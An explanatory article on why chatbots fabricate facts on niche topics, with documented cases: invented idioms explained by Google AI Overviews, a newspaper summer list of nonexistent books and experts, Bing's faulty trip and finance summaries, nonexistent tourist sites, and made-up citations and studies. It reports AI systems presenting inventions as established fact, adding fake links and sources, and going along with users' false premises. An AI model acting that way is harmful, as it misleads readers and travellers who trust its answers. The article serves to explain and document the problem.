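# How chatbots invent trends, places, recipes and sources on niche topics

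## What a fabricated fact is and how a chatbot comes to write one

A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers typed questions using a large language model, a program that has learned the statistical patterns of an enormous body of text. Sometimes the model produces a fluent statement that has no support in the facts or in any source it received, in the same assured tone as the rest of the answer. This is commonly called a hallucination. A hallucination that invents something outright, such as a trend, place, recipe, person or research paper, rather than getting a detail wrong about something real, is a fabrication, though the word implies no intent.

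Questions about niche facts, meaning facts that appear rarely in the text a model trained on, easily lead chatbots to fabricate answers. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, as they report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and placed it at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a thesis on algebraic methods from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one on algorithms for playing games from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. Each reply still had the same form as a correct one because of how chatbots generate text.

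### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) describe the simplest chatbot as a next-word predictor run repeatedly in this way. The loop itself does not check whether the text is true.

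Suppose there were a village called Little Tarrow that had held an eel fair every October since 1974. Someone asks a chatbot when the fair began, and it has so far written "The fair began in". If the training text mentioned the fair often, 1974 will have nearly all the probability. If the text mentioned it once or never, the probability will be spread over the years when village fairs tend to begin, with perhaps 5% on 1962, 4% on 1974 and a little on each of dozens of others. The chatbot still draws a year, and the finished sentence looks the same as one based on a hundred newspaper reports.

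Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) describes a model that was asked about the target of the drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes one that differs by a letter. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that low values restrict a model to its most probable tokens. This makes the answer more consistent but doesn't make it true. At the lowest temperature, the model in the Little Tarrow example would give 1962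 every time.

### What training puts into the model

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections in a neural network, and training is what sets them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions better. For text, the usual measure of a bad prediction is the cross-entropy loss, which Horokh and Rizzo write in this form:

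L(p̂) = E_{x∼p} [ −Σᵢ log p̂(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here x is a passage from the distribution of training text, p, and xᵢ is its i-th token. p̂(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it, and E is the average over passages. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, the penalty for that token is about 0.7; if it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The formula doesn't measure whether a passage is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no labels mark statements as true or false, and the model is trained only on examples of fluent language. If a hoax and an encyclopedia entry both survive the developers' filtering, they train the model in the same way.

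A model still learns facts during training, because they help with prediction. A model that puts a high probability on "Paris" after "the capital of France is" incurs a smaller penalty than one that doesn't. Stored knowledge is what a model can produce from its trained weights, without looking anything up. The weights hold no catalogue of documents and the claims in each, so, as de Boer and colleagues observe, text that comes from stored knowledge has no record of its origins. Models also retain common facts far better than rare ones.

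Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may well add more questions, as if continuing a quiz. The second stage, post-training, trains it to answer. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which they reward responses that people prefer or, in fields like mathematics and programming, responses that a checker can verify. Many newer models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, generating it token by token like the rest of their text.

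Post-training can also teach a model to abstain, which means saying that it does not know, or that the thing does not seem to exist, instead of answering. In OpenAI's 2025 figures for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The share of correct answers hardly changed, so the fall in errors corresponds almost entirely to the rise in abstention.

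Next-token prediction explains why a chatbot's inventions are fluent, but whether it invents a fact or abstains depends on what its training left out and what it rewarded. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question could also be a next-token predictor, and it would never hallucinate. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, holds that hallucinations will persist for as long as next-token prediction remains at the core of these systems. NIST, the US standards agency, describes them in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) as a natural result of the design of generative models. Kalai and colleagues are more careful. They note that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and their mathematical analysis covers every model that fits the distribution of language, whether or not it works by predicting the next word.

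### Stored knowledge and retrieved pages

A chatbot is more than its model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. When such a system searches the web, it adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input. The model still predicts tokens using the same weights, but the probabilities now also depend on the new text. With the Little Tarrow parish newsletter in the input, 1974 becomes by far the most likely year. Tying an answer in this way to retrieved documents that a reader can check is called grounding.

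### Four ways to be wrong about an eel fair

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a short history of the Little Tarrow fair, which is a real event. The chatbot may get a detail wrong by writing that the fair began in 1962. It may also invent a custom the village has never had, such as crowning an Eel King at the end of the day. Two surveys make this distinction between wrong details and inventions. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates factual contradiction from factual fabrication. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the wrong detail a factual inconsistency and rates it the most common kind.

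The chatbot may also give the right year, 1974, but cite a book on the region's fairs that does not exist. This is an invented reference. In a content failure, the cited work is real but does not say what the chatbot attributes to it. A reader who checks only the year will not notice either error.

Finally, the chatbot may search the web, find a joke page about the fair's Viking founders, and repeat its false claim as history. In December 2024 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above search results, gave directors and a release date for a film called *Encanto 2*. The software developer Simon Willison followed the link to a wiki of fan-made ideas for films that do not exist. Shao recounts a similar case from February 2025, in which AI Overview cited an April Fools' story about microscopic bees that power computers.

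What follows is mainly about invented things and invented sources, but the four errors can overlap. Kalai's dissertation exists, so a false title for it is a wrong detail, but no dissertation has that title, so anyone who cites it is citing an invented reference. A chatbot can also respond to one question with both a real thing in the wrong place and an invented thing. Horokh and Rizzo report that when asked "What does PGGB stand for?", Claude Sonnet 4 generated candidates that included Pacific Gas and Electric Company, a real firm with different initials, and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which matches the initials but does not exist.

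### Disputes over the word

People disagree about whether a repeated falsehood is a hallucination. Under the definition above it isn't, since the model received a source that supports it. Mike Caulfield, whom Willison quotes, complains that people now apply the word to any error, when it first meant claims that a model made up. Willison had called *Encanto 2* a hallucination, but conceded after objections that the model had only summarized the text it received. On this revised view, the fault lay with Google's system as a whole. That seems right, and the distinction affects the remedy, because better selection of pages would have prevented the *Encanto 2* error but can't help with an answer that draws on no page.

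*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests mainly from researchers at Meta, goes further and separates hallucination from factual error. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic) or with its input (intrinsic). By this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Conversely, if a document in the input places the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is factually correct.

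Other writers use "extrinsic" for any added content that the source document cannot confirm, so the same label covers different errors in different papers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that differences in results between benchmarks partly reflect differences in definitions. A hallucination rate means little without the definition behind it. The disagreement matters less for outright fabrications. An Eel King who appears nowhere in Little Tarrow, the training text or the input is a hallucination under all these definitions.

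Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing false memories without meaning to deceive, to "hallucination". They argue that a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. NIST also uses "confabulation". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details can change them.

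### Questions that leave room for invention

The wording of a question can also lead a chatbot to invent a fact. A question may contain a false presupposition, which is an untrue assumption, such as that the thing asked about exists. De Boer and colleagues cite an old trick question: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People and language models alike may answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. "Who was the first Eel King of Little Tarrow?" also contains a false presupposition, but general knowledge is no help in spotting it.

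Open-ended generation means writing a long, free-form answer where many different answers would be acceptable. A request for the history of a village fair is open-ended, unlike a question about someone's birthday, which has one right answer. According to NIST, statistical prediction is especially likely to produce false or inconsistent output when a prompt is open-ended and calls for a long response, or when the subject requires expertise or an understanding of context.

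An example from Bang and colleagues combines the two. The user writes, "Tell me about a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse." No such shop exists, but the request assumes it does and leaves the form of the reply open. In their illustration, the model should have abstained but instead responds that Storyhouse is known for its unique collections of novels.

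## Documented cases: trends, memes, sayings and experts that never existed

By 2023 people were already testing real chatbots with questions like the Storyhouse one. One Tumblr user, @indigofoxpaws, asked ChatGPT to explain the "linoleum harvest" meme on Tumblr. No such meme existed, but ChatGPT explained it anyway. The user sent screenshots to Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, and Shane discussed them that year in a post called *Trolling chatbots with made-up memes*. Shane pointed out that companies often pitch chatbots as a way to retrieve information, but chatbots will "retrieve" whatever the user asks for, real or not.

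Memes suit this kind of test because real ones are often absurd, and many leave little trace outside the site where they began. A strange phrase that appears nowhere in the training text could therefore easily be a real meme.

A commenter in a forum thread about Shane's post described trying a similar test, though the commenter's account is the only evidence for it. The commenter first asked a chatbot to summarize the presidency of Herman Cain, a businessman who sought the Republican nomination in 2012 but was never president. The chatbot kept replying that Cain had not been president. The commenter then asked about a nonexistent "boron pastry" meme. This time the chatbot invented an origin, a Reddit user's attempt at a recipe, along with steps such as whispering the secrets of time and space into the dough. It also falsely claimed that the post had inspired parodies about other "element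 pastries".

When the commenter went back to President Cain, the chatbot gave a mostly accurate account of Cain's career and no longer objected to the title. The commenter concluded that the invented meme had made it less likely to object. One conversation can't establish that, because a chatbot's replies vary randomly and another attempt might have gone differently. The chatbot treated the two false premises differently most likely because its training text contains a great deal about who has been president, and probably nothing that would contradict a claim about a minor joke on Reddit.

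### Made-up sayings in Google Search

In April 2025, Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios, an author, noticed that typing an invented saying into Google, followed by the word "meaning", could bring up an explanation from AI Overviews. Tangermann reports in *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice* that Wilson-Anastasios tried "peanut butter platform heels" and got an answer describing the phrase as a reference to a scientific experiment in which peanut butter was used to show how diamonds form under high pressure. The phrase does not refer to such an experiment, whether or not one took place.

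Greg Jenner posted the best-known example on Bluesky. He had searched for the meaning of "you can't lick a badger twice", and AI Overviews answered that the idiom means you can't trick the same person twice.

Journalists then tried phrases of their own. Laptop Mag's *Google's AI Overview is hallucinating again, this time with hilarious fake idioms* (2025) includes several, among them "Short grass doesn't pay the bills", which was explained as advice to concentrate on work that brings in money. That is a fair reading of the words. Tangermann's article shows an answer for "never wash a rabbit in a cabbage" that treats the invented saying as real but contains sensible advice about rabbits, which keep themselves clean and find baths stressful. Phrases with no plausible meaning got odder answers. When Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* tested "You can't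 golf without a fish", the AI Overview interpreted the fish as a golf ball, on the grounds that the two have a similar shape.

The meanings also varied between answers. Tangermann's article gives two explanations of "the bicycle eats first", one that cyclists should eat enough carbohydrates and the other that a beginner should learn to balance before trying anything harder. This is confabulation in the narrower sense of an arbitrary error. An invented idiom, unlike a real one, has no settled use that would keep repeated answers consistent.

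Some answers came with links that looked like sources. Willison (2025) made up the saying "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got an explanation in which the swan symbolized something small and harmless. The answer included two links, one about Hurricane Milton as a possible "black swan event" and the other to a 2014 article titled "Coping with Black Swans". Both share words with the saying but are unrelated to it. Willison objected that the links made the answer look more credible than it was.

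Nobody had to investigate whether these phrases were real, because the people asking had invented them. Google's results page sometimes contained evidence of this too. When Android Authority tested its own invented phrases for *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), the page said there were no results for the exact phrase, but the summary still explained it without mentioning this.

The wording of the search seems to have helped produce the false explanations. Laptop Mag recommends adding "meaning", "explanation" or "backstory" to a fake idiom, and each of these words presupposes that the saying has one. Slashdot's *Google AI Fabricates Explanations For Nonexistent Idioms* (2025) quotes Ziang Xiao, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, who blamed next-word prediction and the models' tendency to please the user. Journalists' tests can't separate the two causes because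 they didn't systematically compare different wordings of the same question.

### What Google changed

Google had dealt with a version of this problem a year earlier, when AI Overviews recommended eating rocks. Google (2024) acknowledged a weakness in handling nonsensical queries and satire. It described the question "How many rocks should I eat?" as a data void, a topic on which the web has little good material. It also set out to detect nonsensical queries and show no AI Overview for them.

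On 24 April 2025, while the badger saying was in the news, Google gave Android Authority a similar account. It said that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited content available, and sometimes an AI Overview also appears to provide context. Google said it had rolled out improvements to keep AI Overviews from appearing for data voids. But Straight Arrow's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* reports that Google spokesperson Meghann Farnsworth conceded that nonsensical prompts were still likely to produce strange results.

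The restrictions worked unevenly. PC Gamer's *AI Overview is still 'yes, and'-ing completely made up idioms*, a follow-up to Tangermann's article, describes a search for the meaning of "Never send an AI to do a human's job". The writer got a notice that no AI Overview was available, but a colleague got an explanation that mentioned Agent Smith from *The Matrix*. The writer then got an explanation after changing "human's job" to "man's job", but not with "woman's job". "Never cook a processor next to your GPU" produced an explanation on two occasions, first about badly matched computer parts and then about the risks of repairing a graphics card in an oven.

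One would expect this pattern from a remedy that withholds answers without changing how the model produces them. When a phrase gets past the filter, the model still invents an explanation as it did before. Even when the filter works, it does little to help users, because they can't tell from a missing summary that the saying is false.

### In defence of the badger answer

Several readers of the Slashdot story thought Google's system had done nothing wrong. One argued that asking for an explanation of a phrase is in effect asking what explanation would make sense. Another said people would do much the same. If you stopped them in the street and asked what "a loose dog won't surf" means, some would admit they didn't know, but many would assume it was a real idiom they had missed and try to work it out.

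This argument has considerable merit, because speakers coin expressions all the time and listeners usually understand them without a dictionary. Someone who meets an unfamiliar phrase in a novel may want a sensible guess, and the badger answer is one. Even Engadget, which treated the episode as a failure, granted that the reading was logical. It objected that the answer presented the phrase as an established saying.

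Chatbots can, however, present a guess as a guess. Another commenter posted ChatGPT's reply to the loose-dog question, which began by stating that the phrase does not appear in established idiom dictionaries and then explored what it might mean. A reader gets the same interpretation and also learns that the phrase has no known use. A third system, Claude, apparently responded that it didn't recognize such phrases and requested context. These are also forum anecdotes, but they show that by April 2025 chatbots had options besides inventing a history or refusing to help.

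In the same thread, one commenter joked that AI was acting like "a hogshead in the duckpond". Someone else put the phrase to a chatbot, which called it a wonderfully vivid idiom. The chatbot explained that a hogshead is a large barrel, which would be clumsy and disruptive in a duck pond, so the phrase must describe a person who behaves that way. The first commenter replied that the expression came from their grandfather, who used "hogshead" to mean a fool and would put almost anything after it. The chatbot had come close to the general sense but got the reason wrong, so its answer would have been useless to someone asking where the phrase came from.

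Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, defends silly answers on different grounds. Sarkar argues that people who ask an AI system how many rocks to eat already know the answer and want something to laugh at and share, so a correct reply would disappoint them. The paper therefore distinguishes superficially correct answers, which are true, from discursively correct ones, which give the asker the material for conversation they wanted. On this view, once a question has become a well-known joke, nearly everyone who types it is joining in the joke, and only a false answer is discursively correct.

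Sarkar developed the argument between August and December 2024, before the idiom craze, but it fits the craze well. Hardly anyone who searched for the badger idiom wanted to learn about badgers. Sarkar concludes that researchers shouldn't use answers to joke queries to motivate improvements to AI systems or group those answers with real failures. Sarkar adds that part of the jokes' appeal is an imaginary naive user who might take the answer seriously, and that everyone sharing the joke pretends this person exists.

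Both defences work best when the answer only interprets words. They are weaker when the answer adds new facts. The "platform heels" answer included a peanut butter experiment, and the boron pastry reply included an origin on Reddit and a history of parodies. Someone who wanted a plausible meaning did not ask for these details and has no way to recognize them as guesses. Willison's two links are worse because a link encourages readers to believe that someone else has confirmed the answer.

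Sarkar accepts that this defence also requires the asker to be able to tell that the answer is false. Sarkar concedes that real misunderstanding is a risk when errors are subtler or readers lack the relevant background, but the essay leaves those cases for later work. A freelance writer in Chicago provided such a case within weeks of the badger.

### Books and experts in a summer supplement

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* included a special section called "Heat Index", a guide to summer activities that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had run the Thursday before. Its reading list recommended a novel attributed to Isabel Allende about a coastal family facing rising seas, described as her first climate fiction novel. It also recommended *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller attributed to Andy Weir in which a programmer discovers a conscious AI. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated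 Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* reported that neither book exists. Both writers are real, and the plots were close to what a reader might expect of them.

The model invented most of the titles on the list. The last five were real, including Ian McEwan's *Atonement* and Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*, so a reader who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. CBS News noted that the list even gave the correct year for *Dandelion Wine*, 1957. The real books were old, which is odd for a 2025 summer reading list. A request for new books may have pushed the model toward titles too recent or too obscure for its training text, but this is a guess because the exact request is not on record.

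The writer, Marco Buscaglia, told *The Washington Post* that he had thought of consulting the book site Goodreads or phoning local bookshops but asked a chatbot instead, IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list* reports. He wasn't sure whether he had used ChatGPT or Claude. He said that he normally checked such material but had not done so this time.

The reading list drew most of the attention, but the articles on lifestyle trends had the same problem. Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025) recounts that one, on hammocks, quoted a Dr. Jennifer Campos, a professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado, citing a 2023 research paper. Defector could find no trace of Campos online. A piece on summer food trends quoted Dr. Catherine Furst, a food anthropologist at Cornell University, on the popularity of butter boards. A Cornell spokesperson said that Furst does not work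 there, according to *The Atlantic*'s report *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (2025). Both universities are real and "food anthropologist" is a believable job, but the experts seem to have been invented.

The supplement also made false claims about real people. The hammock article quoted Brianna Madia, who has written a book about living in a van, and credited the remark to a 2023 interview with *Outside* magazine. IBJ reports that Madia spoke to the magazine in 2017 and 2019, but neither interview mentions hammocks, and none of the magazine's online stories from 2023 mentions Madia. The supplement also identified a man named Ellison as a park service employee. Ellison told *The Atlantic* that he had never worked there or communicated with Buscaglia. A quick search that would expose Furst can miss this kind of error, because Madia and Ellison are real people.

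The *Sun-Times* had licensed the section from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst. Victor Lim of Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Sun-Times*, told 404 Media that his company had not reviewed the section and had wrongly assumed that King Features would have (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The fabrications came to light only after publication, when a book podcaster named Tina spotted the list and posted about it on Threads. Rachael King then shared it on Bluesky, and it spread from there. King Features later fired Buscaglia, according to Fortune (2025). He also acknowledged using AI for other stories in the section, eWeek reports.

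The effects outlasted the scandal. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that library patrons had been asking for books invented by AI since late 2022, and that the problem grew over the summer as people requested titles from the list. Sarkar's naive user was imaginary in the case of the rocks, but here the chatbot's first user believed the answer, as did people who saw it with no chatbot's name attached.

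### The EFF staff who weren't

In June 2026, Techdirt republished an article by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about a similar set of experts on News-USA Today, a website with no connection to the newspaper *USA Today*. Over two months, the site had quoted Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen as EFF experts, but the EFF employs none of them. Some of the site's articles covered subjects on which the EFF might well comment, such as police use of surveillance cameras, but one was about an Alabama family whose son had gone missing in Japan.

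The EFF tried the contacts listed on the site and got no reply. On 9 June, after those attempts, the site published an article quoting "Jared Cohen" as the EFF's executive director, though the EFF has no executive director by that name.

The prompts behind these articles are unknown, and so is the model, if there was one. Richman writes of the site "hallucinating or fabricating" staff and leaves open the possibility that it did not use AI. A chatbot is the likeliest explanation because the quotations closely resemble those from the Heat Index experts, which also attach a plausible name to a real institution that a journalist would naturally call. But a person could have made up the names as easily. Without a confession like Buscaglia's, the case is weaker evidence about language models than the supplement is, though it is stronger evidence that invented experts still reached publication in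 2026.

### How much the anecdotes can prove

The supplement alone shows that a chatbot can produce nonexistent books in response to an ordinary request, with nobody trying to trick it. In nearly all the cases, the invented part is attached to something real, such as a website, a novelist or a university, and a hurried reader is likely to recognize the real part.

Posts of absurd answers can't show how often chatbots invent things, because people share the answers that amuse them. Suppose AI Overviews answered a million searches for odd phrases and invented something absurd in 1% of them. If half of the 10,000 users who got those inventions posted them, and one in a thousand of the other users posted a sensible answer, there would be 5,000 posts of inventions and 990 of sensible answers. About 83% of the posts would then show an invention, although 99% of the answers were fine. If the true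 rate of invention were 50%, that share would rise to 99.8%, a difference that someone scrolling through the posts would hardly notice.

Some of the examples that circulate are also fake. During the rocks and glue episode, Google said that some of the screenshots people were sharing showed AI Overviews that had never appeared, and advised anyone who saw one to run the search themselves. That is a reasonable check, but failing to reproduce a screenshot doesn't prove it was fake, because answers vary from one search to the next and Google keeps changing the system. Because of such changes and variation, the idiom answers of April 2025 are also little evidence of how often the models of late 2026 would explain a new made-up idiom.

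The bias runs the other way for inventions that nobody was looking for. Richman could identify the false experts because the EFF knows its own staff, and a podcaster who follows new novels was well placed to notice a missing one. A made-up quotation from a minor consultant in an article about garden furniture might have no reader who knows enough to object. Public cases include only the inventions that someone caught, so they are a lower bound, and it is unknown how far the true number exceeds it.

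To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose the questions before they see the answers and count the dull replies as well as the funny ones. A 2026 test of AI Overviews did this, but Google objected that the test's questions did not fully represent what ordinary users search for. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Deep View that the objection was "somewhat valid", but that outside tests were still crucial because a company that measures its own product has a conflict of interest (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026).

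## Documented cases: venues, recipes, papers and posts that never existed

We can't use the cases below to estimate how often chatbots invent things either, but several come with more evidence than a funny screenshot. In those cases, someone checked every item in an answer or kept the whole conversation, so we can follow what the chatbot added at each step. Most of the cases date from 2023, and the companies have since replaced the models.

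### Five bars in Mexico City

In February 2023 Microsoft demonstrated a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that searched the web and summarized the results. Google had just shown its own chatbot, Bard, and lost billions of dollars in market value because of a single mistake in that demonstration, according to Gordon (2023). Microsoft's demonstration contained more mistakes, but few people noticed until Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, checked it item by item in a blog post. The AI Incident Database's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023) reproduces the post.

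In a trip plan for Mexico City, Bing listed five places to go at night. Brereton thought only one description, of Guadalajara de Noche, was accurate. According to Bing, Cecconi's Bar had a website for menus and reservations, but Brereton found that it did not. Bing described El Almacen as rustic and charming but didn't mention that it is one of the city's oldest gay bars. It also listed the bar as having no reviews, when it had 500 on Google. El Marra also had many reviews that Bing missed. Bing described the fifth place, Primer Nivel Night Club, as popular with young people. Brereton found one TripAdvisor review from 2014 and no Facebook review later than 2016, and suspected that Bing had invented all the details.

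All five places Bing named in Brereton's post seem to be real, so Bing mostly got details wrong, though it may have invented one description entirely. TechRadar's *Bing's ChatGPT-powered search engine is making stuff up and throwing tantrums* reported that Bing had described bars and restaurants that don't exist, but Brereton's post doesn't make that claim.

The demonstration also listed weak suction, too much noise and a 16-foot cord as drawbacks of a Bissell handheld vacuum cleaner. The article that Bing cited mentions none of these, and the vacuum it recommends is cordless. Brereton noted that Bissell also sells a corded vacuum under the same name, so the list is a content failure but perhaps not an invention. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, first repeated that the vacuum had no cord, then added an apology to Bing.

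Brereton considered Bing's summary of a financial report from the clothing company Gap its worst mistake. Bing gave the operating margin as 5.9%, a figure that appears nowhere in the report. The report gives 4.6% or 3.9%, depending on the treatment of certain charges. Bing also said Gap expected sales to grow by a low double-digit percentage, when Gap expected them to fall. The opening sentence about total sales was correct, probably because Bing had copied it. Bing invented numbers even though the real ones were all in the document it was summarizing, so it had no need to rely on stored knowledge.

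### Places that travellers set out to find

Two tourists in Peru set off for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. They had paid about €140 to get to a remote road without a guide or a destination, according to a 2025 BBC report summarized in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026). A local guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, overheard them talking and stopped them. He told the BBC that AI programs combine pictures and names "to create a fantasy", Futurism reports, and warned that travellers could end up at 4,000 metres without oxygen or a phone signal.

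The same BBC report describes a couple in Japan who used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike. ChatGPT gave them the wrong hours for the ropeway down the mountain, which left them stuck at the top in the dark. The mountain and ropeway were real, but a wrong detail about a real place can be as dangerous as an invented place.

Tourists who may never have used a chatbot went looking for hot springs in Tasmania that did not exist. In July 2025 the tour company Tasmania Tours published an article on its website about the island's seven best hot springs experiences. The list included Weldborough Hot Springs, described as a peaceful forest retreat and a favourite with hikers. Weldborough is a real village, but it has no hot springs. Kristy Probert, who owns the hotel there, told CNN that the first calls came in September and that she was soon getting about five a day, with two or three people turning up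 in person (Ralphs, 2026: *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*). A group of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour to look for the springs.

The company's owner said that an outside marketing firm had produced the article with AI, and that it went online while he was abroad and unable to review it. Nobody has published the prompt. The list included the real thermal springs at Hastings, but also Liaweenee, which it described as the coldest place in Australia. Including such a place in an article on hot springs suggests that the writer, human or AI, needed seven entries and ran out of real ones.

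Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher at Southern Cross University, told CNN that research suggests 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a mistake. An itinerary may contain dozens of opening hours, distances and prices, and one error might be enough to include it in the 90%.

The newest case involves a suspended festival in Jurilovca, a village in Romania's Danube Delta. The annual festival celebrated fish borscht, a soup associated with the local Lipovan minority. Attendance grew from 200 people in 2009 to 157,000 in 2024, according to the town hall's figures in Eventya's *Lipovenesc Borscht Festival from Jurilovca* (2025). Eventya also lists an edition for 6 and 7 September 2025, but Agerpres' *In Danube Delta tourism meets debate* (2026) reports that the village suspended the festival that year for lack of money. Sîrbu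 (2026) writes in *Turiști induși în eroare de AI* that the town hall announced there would be no festival in 2026 either.

More than ten coaches came anyway on the first weekend of September 2026, along with visitors in their own cars. The mayor asked ChatGPT about the festival and was told it was taking place that weekend, according to Tescan (2026) in *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival*.

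ChatGPT probably did not start the rumour. PCWPlus' *Rengeteg turista jelent meg egy, a ChatGPT által meghirdetett halfesztiválon* reports that several travel agencies had been advertising the festival since early summer, some for late August and others for early September, and that the village had only partly succeeded in stopping them. Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026) also reports that the false news appeared on social media first and that ChatGPT confirmed it later.

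The news reports don't show whether ChatGPT found the agencies' advertisements through a web search or answered from stored knowledge. If it found the advertisements, it repeated a false source, as Google did with *Encanto 2*. If it used stored knowledge, it may have said the festival would happen again because it was held every September. Either way, visitors who checked the agencies' claim with ChatGPT would have thought a second source had confirmed it.

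### Recipes that nobody had cooked

A recipe is harder to call false than a festival date, because a new combination of ingredients may well work. In March 2023 a New Zealand recipe writer tested whether ChatGPT could write recipes from photographs of dishes, as RNZ's *ChatGPT a recipe for culinary disaster* (2023) describes. ChatGPT identified the writer's own chocolate cake, made with sour cream and red wine, as creamy pasta with shrimp and mushrooms, and in another conversation as a salad with grilled chicken and hard-boiled eggs. It mistook a bowl of mayonnaise for a salad and banana honey ice cream for spaghetti with Italian sausage. It recognized pumpkin soup as soup but did not identify the pumpkin.

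ChatGPT produced recipes for these dishes in under 30 seconds, and the writer found every recipe clear and easy to follow. A reader with only the recipe could not have known it was for the wrong dish.

ChatGPT may never have received the photographs. OpenAI didn't let ordinary users submit images until September 2023, and when the writer complained, the chatbot replied that it relied on the text description it got. If so, ChatGPT was inventing dishes rather than misreading pictures, which would also explain why the cake became pasta in one conversation and salad in another. Toward the end of the test, it described a photograph of spaghetti with tomato sauce mostly correctly. It had already answered "pasta" for a cake and an ice cream, so it was likely to be right eventually, though the writer suggested that it might be learning.

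The writer then described the chocolate cake in words and got detailed instructions for it. When asked where the recipe came from, ChatGPT replied that it had combined and adapted elements of several recipes, but it named none of them. Tash McGill, president of Food Writers New Zealand, objected that people use a recipe because it is "meant to be a guaranteed equation", and that a generated one has no such guarantee. Even when every step is sensible, a generated recipe falsely implies that someone has cooked it. The article does not report that anyone cooked the results.

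In *I Asked ChatGPT To Provide Citations. It Hallucinated Its Sources*, Chip Street describes asking ChatGPT for a 500-word article on the best vegan recipes for air fryers. ChatGPT supplied six recipes without sources. When Street told it to cite its sources, it added the names of websites such as Minimalist Baker. When Street told it to include links, it added one for each recipe. One link worked, and the other five led to error pages on real sites.

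A dead link can mean that a site has moved its pages, so Street searched the five sites for the recipes and found none. Street also found no copies of the pages in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The archive is incomplete, so one missing page would prove little, but five missing from both the archive and the live sites are strong evidence that ChatGPT invented the addresses. One address contained a date in 2020, as a real blog address might. Repeating the test gave much the same result.

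The date of Street's test is uncertain. The article mentions the *Sun-Times* reading list of May 2025, but it also describes ChatGPT as relying on an older database, which fits a 2023 model better.

### Two papers and two apologies

Over three prompts, ChatGPT went from giving Street plausible recipes to giving false evidence for them. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant who has studied citations since graduate school, got false evidence without asking for any. In *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me*, Davis (2023) describes asking ChatGPT two questions about scientific controversies in January 2023. ChatGPT accurately answered the first, whether childhood vaccination causes autism. When he asked whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles, it replied that a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had found that tweeted articles received 9% more citations.

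Davis knew the research on this question but not that study. A 20-minute search of the literature and AAAS press releases didn't find it, and an editor at *Science*, the association's journal, hadn't heard of it either. The organization and the research question are real, and 9% is a believable effect. As with President Cain and the boron pastry, the chatbot answered accurately on the subject that its training text must cover far more fully.

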